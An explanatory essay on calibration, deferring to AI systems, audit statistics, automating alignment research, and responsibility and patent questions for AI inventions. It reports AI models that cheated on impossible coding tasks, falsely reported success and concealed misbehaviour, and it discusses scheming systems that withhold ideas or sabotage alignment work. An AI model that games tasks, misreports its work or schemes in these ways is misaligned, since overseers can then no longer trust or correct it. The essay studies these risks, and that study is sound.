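A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that when it claims to be 70% sure, it is right about 70% of the time. A calibrated system can still be wrong very often, but calibration helps people notice errors because they can concentrate on the cases where the system is unsure.

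*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes a method called learning to defer, in which a rule sends each case to either the system or a person. If all errors are equally bad, the best rule sends a case to the person whenever:

chance that the person is right > chance that the system's best answer is right

Suppose the person is right 85% of the time on every kind of case, while the system is right 95% of the time on four fifths of cases and 60% of the time on the rest. The system alone would be right 88% of the time. Sending the hard fifth to the person raises this to 93%. But if the system's confidence score is also 95% on the hard cases, the rule sends none of them to the person, and accuracy stays at 88%.

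### What a clean record can show

If a process has 20 steps, and each succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, the whole process succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). With 100 such steps, it succeeds only about 37% of the time. For a 20-step process to succeed 99% of the time, each step can fail only about once in 2,000 attempts.

Checks between steps help a great deal. If a check caught nine in ten failures and the system repaired them, the 20-step process would succeed 98% of the time. The success rate also depends on whether steps fail independently. If one misread question spoils every step, the failures are concentrated in a few runs, and more of the other runs succeed. A step that crashes wastes time, but one that silently drops half the trials is worse because it can produce a convincing but wrong review.

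Audits are also limited by how many cases they check and how many errors the auditors notice. Suppose auditors check 300 randomly chosen reviews and find no serious errors. If the true error rate were 1%, they would get this result only 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9% of the time, so they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When an audit finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases checked. Showing that errors occur less than once in 10,000 reviews therefore takes about 30,000 reviews with no errors. This assumes that the auditors notice every serious error. If they notice only half, finding none in 300 reviews supports a limit of about 2%.

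An audit also provides little evidence about cases unlike the ones it covered. Suppose the 300 reviews followed Ought's six steps, and the system then invents a process that follows citations outward from one good paper. Researchers who found a benefit from iron may mostly cite one another, so the new process could miss the trials that found none. The audit couldn't have revealed this fault, because none of the 300 reviews searched that way.

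The old record still applies to any step the two processes share, such as reading a dose from a table. The team has to build a new record for the new search. After 30 reviews with no errors, it could claim only that the error rate was below about 10%.

The team could instead audit the processes the system has already invented. If experts had thoroughly tested 50 of them and found no serious flaw, the upper limit on the chance of a serious flaw in the next one would be about 6%. But this limit holds only if the next process resembles the earlier ones, which is less likely the more original it is.

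Harder work can also make a system less reliable. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of them by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Auditors who found no problems on ordinary coding tasks would still know little about how often a system cheats or falsely reports success on impossible ones.

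### Carlsmith on which research AI systems could do

Alignment research is a demanding test of whether AI systems could take on both responsibilities. People would rely on them for new methods and for much of the judging, and a wrong conclusion could lead a developer to release a dangerous system. In April 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, considered what it would take for AI systems to do this research as well as the best human experts. He divided research by how people can evaluate it:

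- **"Number-go-up" work** improves a clear measurement, such as how often a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief.
- **Normal science** relies on experiments and formal methods such as mathematics. People have to interpret the results, but they can test an interpretation by making new predictions.
- **Conceptual research** has no such test available when people need to evaluate it, so they have to think and argue about it. Examples include philosophy, long-range forecasting and deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe.

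These categories depend on how people can check the work, not on how much insight it takes. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but physicists could check it with mathematics and measurements, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research.

He was fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds. Scientists have a good record of recognising progress in normal science. Alignment researchers can also experiment on models directly and quickly, without waiting for cells to grow. Companies have strong commercial reasons to solve many of the same evaluation problems in other fields. Anthropic's August 2026 study, whose gains held on withheld benchmarks, supports his optimism about work that people can grade by results.

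Carlsmith was less confident about conceptual research, where experts often disagree even about which work is good. But he thought automated experiments could help there too. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields could reach the same results with the model's help. If so, the method might also help people judge other work beyond their expertise.

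People can also judge a piece of work partly by its source. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi because most suspects couldn't invent one, but the alibi is much weaker evidence if this suspect could. A reviewer who trusts a programmer's honesty only has to look for ordinary mistakes, not for bugs hidden on purpose.

Reviewers would need much higher standards if an AI system might be scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A scheming system might also withhold good ideas, and reviewers couldn't detect this just by finding that its other work is sound. Success in biology would be less reassuring, because the system might behave well there and sabotage only alignment research.

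Carlsmith saw three ways forward. The first capable systems might not scheme, developers might learn to detect and prevent scheming, or developers might use untrusted systems only for work they could check very thoroughly. He considered the last option frightening and thought it should be temporary. He also thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming. METR's later finding that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour is a reason for more caution, although hiding a shortcut doesn't show that a model has a long-term plan.

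### Mistakes that nobody intends

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no system is scheming. They worry most about tasks that have no clear standard and that people systematically misjudge. As with AI judges, training systems to satisfy human reviewers would favour the mistakes that reviewers miss. AI systems may also make kinds of mistake that reviewers don't expect, and produce more work than anyone can read carefully.

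Combining papers badly can also produce a wildly overconfident conclusion, even if each paper is sound. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, and each doubles the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, they raise even odds to 1,024 to 1, which leaves a risk of about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the risk is about 10%.

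Science has usually recovered from mistakes like this because later experiments exposed them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers can't rely on later correction for alignment, because a misaligned system might do catastrophic harm after its release before anyone corrects the mistake. A reader replying to Carlsmith in the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* made a similar comparison, saying that researchers who make AI more capable can fail and try again, and can measure their success by something as simple as revenue.

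This is a strong objection to trusting a final safety assessment, but a weaker one to automating the research behind it. Researchers can repeat most experiments on small models at little risk. Carlsmith also accepted that a safety case is partly conceptual. The disagreement is mainly about how far the checkable work can be separated from the rest. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a routine test requires many small judgements that affect the larger conclusions, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret them.

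Their claim that AI systems' mistakes will be harder to spot than people's also rests mostly on argument rather than measurement. To test it, they suggest that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team look for them with AI help. This would estimate the share of errors that the checks miss, which an ordinary audit can't reveal.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, expects AI to take over much of the technical work but not, at least for the next 18 months, the judgement of whether a precise question captures the original concern. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that a handover might go well at first and make people complacent. Early successes would be a poor guide if the later tasks were harder to check.

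### When to defer to a system

People often delegate to someone whose values differ from theirs. An investor may use a financial adviser despite disliking the fees, because the adviser knows more about investments. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) analyses when such delegation makes sense.

They first suppose that a person and a system want the same things but have different beliefs. The person should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if, for any payoff and any amount *t*:

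her expected payoff, given that the system expects at least *t* ≥ *t*

She must fully defer to the system's expectations. If their values may also differ, she must come to agree with its preferences once she knows what it believes and wants. Few real systems will meet these conditions.

Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In an example from the paper, a person thinks rain is 50% likely and must decide whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. She believes the system is underconfident. It always rains when the system gives a 60% chance of rain, and it never rains when the system gives a 40% chance. If the ticket costs 50 cents, the system buys it only when it will pay out, for an average gain of 25 cents. At any other price, the system does at least as well as she would. So she should let the system decide whether to buy tickets, even though it is badly calibrated.

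Herrmann and colleagues also consider a system's reach, meaning the options it has and the situations it gets into. Reach matters a great deal for invention because a system might find treatments no person would have thought of, or ways to manipulate patients no person would have tried. A good record on familiar decisions is therefore not enough to show that its expanded options will do more good than harm.

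*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. A programmer hands over trust if her AI system could plant a security hole without her noticing. She hands over decisions if she accepts nearly every design the system suggests. The draft predicts that powerful people will tend to hand over trust too early and decisions too late. One reader found handing over trust hard to define, since a company's employees could also destroy the company if they all acted together, and preferred to ask how much oversight and how many checks remain, which is easier to measure.

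In February 2026, *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, considered the extreme case, in which AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing the risks and choosing a strategy. It proposed deferring to systems only slightly more capable than this work requires, because more capable ones are harder to oversee and may be more likely to scheme. The systems would need judgement roughly as good as that of top human experts. They wouldn't have to be perfect, because they could help improve the next generation.

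This improvement depends on the first systems being good enough to recognise better judgement in their successors. That is hard to test because developers need to know how a system behaves on work they can't check, at a scale too large to try even once. They would have to extrapolate from smaller tasks that they can check. Redwood guessed that deference would have a better than 90% chance of going well, but this assumes a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers, and most of the proposal sets scheming aside.

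Redwood would much prefer that developers had more time, but argued that deferring to AI systems in a hurry might be the best remaining option if they couldn't get it. It didn't claim that this would be safe. Its suggestion of deferring on some tasks and not others is more useful for less desperate situations.

### Four divisions of labour

The table compares four ways of dividing the inventing and the judging. Work is reversible if people can undo its effects at a tolerable cost.

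| Arrangement | What limits its reliability | Work it suits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A machine invents and an external check decides | Whether the check covers everything that matters | Reversible work, and irreversible work if the check comes first |
| A machine invents and people judge | How much they can read and which errors they miss | Small amounts of irreversible work that people understand |
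| A machine invents, another model judges and people spot-check | Errors the models share, and delays in finding them | Large amounts of reversible work |
| A machine does both | Errors it repeats when judging, with nobody assigned to notice them | Cheap, reversible work whose faults soon become obvious |

An external check is best when it is complete and available in time. Engineers can verify a new way to multiply matrices before using it. But the clinic can't find out whether a review procedure leaves patients less tired until some of them have followed its advice. The clinic could start with a small group of closely monitored patients, so that a bad procedure harms fewer people.

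Human judgement suits irreversible work only if people have the time and knowledge to use it. A doctor who must approve 200 long reviews a day will probably miss serious errors. People may also disagree about what to approve on conceptual questions, but they can at least recognise the disagreement and delay a decision they can't undo.

Spot checks are good for estimating how often errors occur but poor at catching each one. Suppose a system writes 1,000 reviews a week and 10 contain a serious error. Another model catches 7, and people check a random 5% of the reviews that pass. Even if these people never miss an error, they will find a faulty review only about once every seven weeks. By then, about 20 will have got through. That is acceptable if the team can withdraw and correct them, but not if they have already caused patients lasting harm.

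An AI system could both invent and judge different ways to organise a private reading list, because the user will soon notice if the list is useless. But a clinic shouldn't adopt treatment rules that an AI system invented if only that system has approved them. Redwood's argument for deferring fully to AI on irreversible work depends on the alternatives being worse, which is much harder to show for a review of iron supplements.

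Whether an error is reversible also depends on how soon someone notices it. The clinic can withdraw a faulty procedure in a minute, but it can't undo advice that 5,000 people have already followed. Work that looks reversible can therefore need the same care as irreversible work if nobody is likely to notice its errors.

### Four senses of responsibility

A system can have a creative responsibility without being the one that answers for a mistake. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated four senses of the word, which apply to the clinic as follows:

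- **Role responsibility** is a duty that comes with a position or task. The clinic might assign a system the task of devising its review procedure.
- **Causal responsibility** means having brought something about. The procedure might cause harm because it leaves out a warning.
- **Liability responsibility** means being the one who must pay compensation, accept punishment or take the blame. This could fall on the clinic, a doctor or the system's developer.
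- **Capacity responsibility** is the ability to understand what the rules require, reason about it and control one's conduct accordingly. Whether any current AI system has this ability is a matter of dispute.

The system can therefore fill the role and cause harm while people remain liable. Employers already pay for many mistakes their employees make at work. But employees can usually also be held responsible for their own conduct, and nobody has established that an AI system can be.

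Keeping a person liable does little for safety if that person can't affect the outcome. *Types of Handoff to AIs* compares such a person to a child king whose adviser makes all the real decisions. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls human operators in this position "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. If the clinic makes a doctor answer for every review, it also has to give her time to read each one and the authority to reject it.

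### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. People usually deserve blame only for what they could control and foresee. The makers and users of a learning machine can't fully foresee its behaviour, he argued, and the machine itself isn't a suitable target for blame. There may therefore be harms for which no one deserves blame. The problem is more pressing with invention, because people who ask a system for a new process haven't specified the method themselves.

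Other philosophers dispute that there is a gap. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that our existing ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover such cases. The clinic might not foresee the exact fault in a new procedure, but it can foresee that an untested procedure may have faults. If it used the procedure on every patient after 30 clean reviews, it could fairly be held responsible for that decision. This argument is weaker when a team has tested a process carefully and the failure still surprises everyone.

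The law can provide compensation without settling who deserves blame. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. The new rules are due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured patient could receive money under them, but that wouldn't satisfy a family who wanted to see someone punished who deserved it. John Danaher called this problem a "retribution gap" in 2016.

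An AI system might one day be accountable for its own work. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that the system would have to be committed to the relevant standards, not just behave in ways that happen to meet them. A committed agent can still break a rule, but it can recognise the mistake and try to do better.

He proposes a behavioural test for such a commitment, which doesn't require finding beliefs or desires inside the system. When its limits change, the system must change its strategy to keep performing as well as its resources allow. For example, a system that suddenly had half its usual memory might read fewer papers at a time but still check every patient for haemochromatosis. If it stopped checking patients for it when it could have saved memory elsewhere, it would show a weaker commitment to safety.

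Critics could reply that a system might adapt this well without understanding why safety matters. The test also doesn't show what holding a system accountable would achieve. Fleig-Goldstein notes that a driver who pleads incompetence to avoid a speeding fine may lose her licence. She has reason to want to keep it. A developer can restrict or retrain a faulty system, but that may be closer to repair than to punishment.

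### Who counts as the inventor

Patent law raises a similar question about credit. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents in many countries and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. The European Patent Office's board of appeal ruled against him in 2021, as did a US federal appeals court in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023, all holding that the inventor had to be a person. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021, but its patent office doesn't examine whether an application describes a genuine invention.

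These rulings don't prevent people from patenting inventions they made with AI. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed an application naming Thaler as the inventor and noting that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. The US patent office's November 2025 guidance treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment. It replaced 2024 guidance that required each named person to have contributed significantly to an AI-assisted invention.

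Under the newer guidance, the main question is whether a person conceived the invention, which means forming a definite idea of the complete, working invention. An engineer who designs an encryption circuit and uses AI to refine it can probably meet that standard. It is much less clear whether someone who asks AI for a better circuit and receives a finished design can meet it. A US patent application has to name an inventor, and that person may own a valuable design that no one can truthfully claim to have invented.
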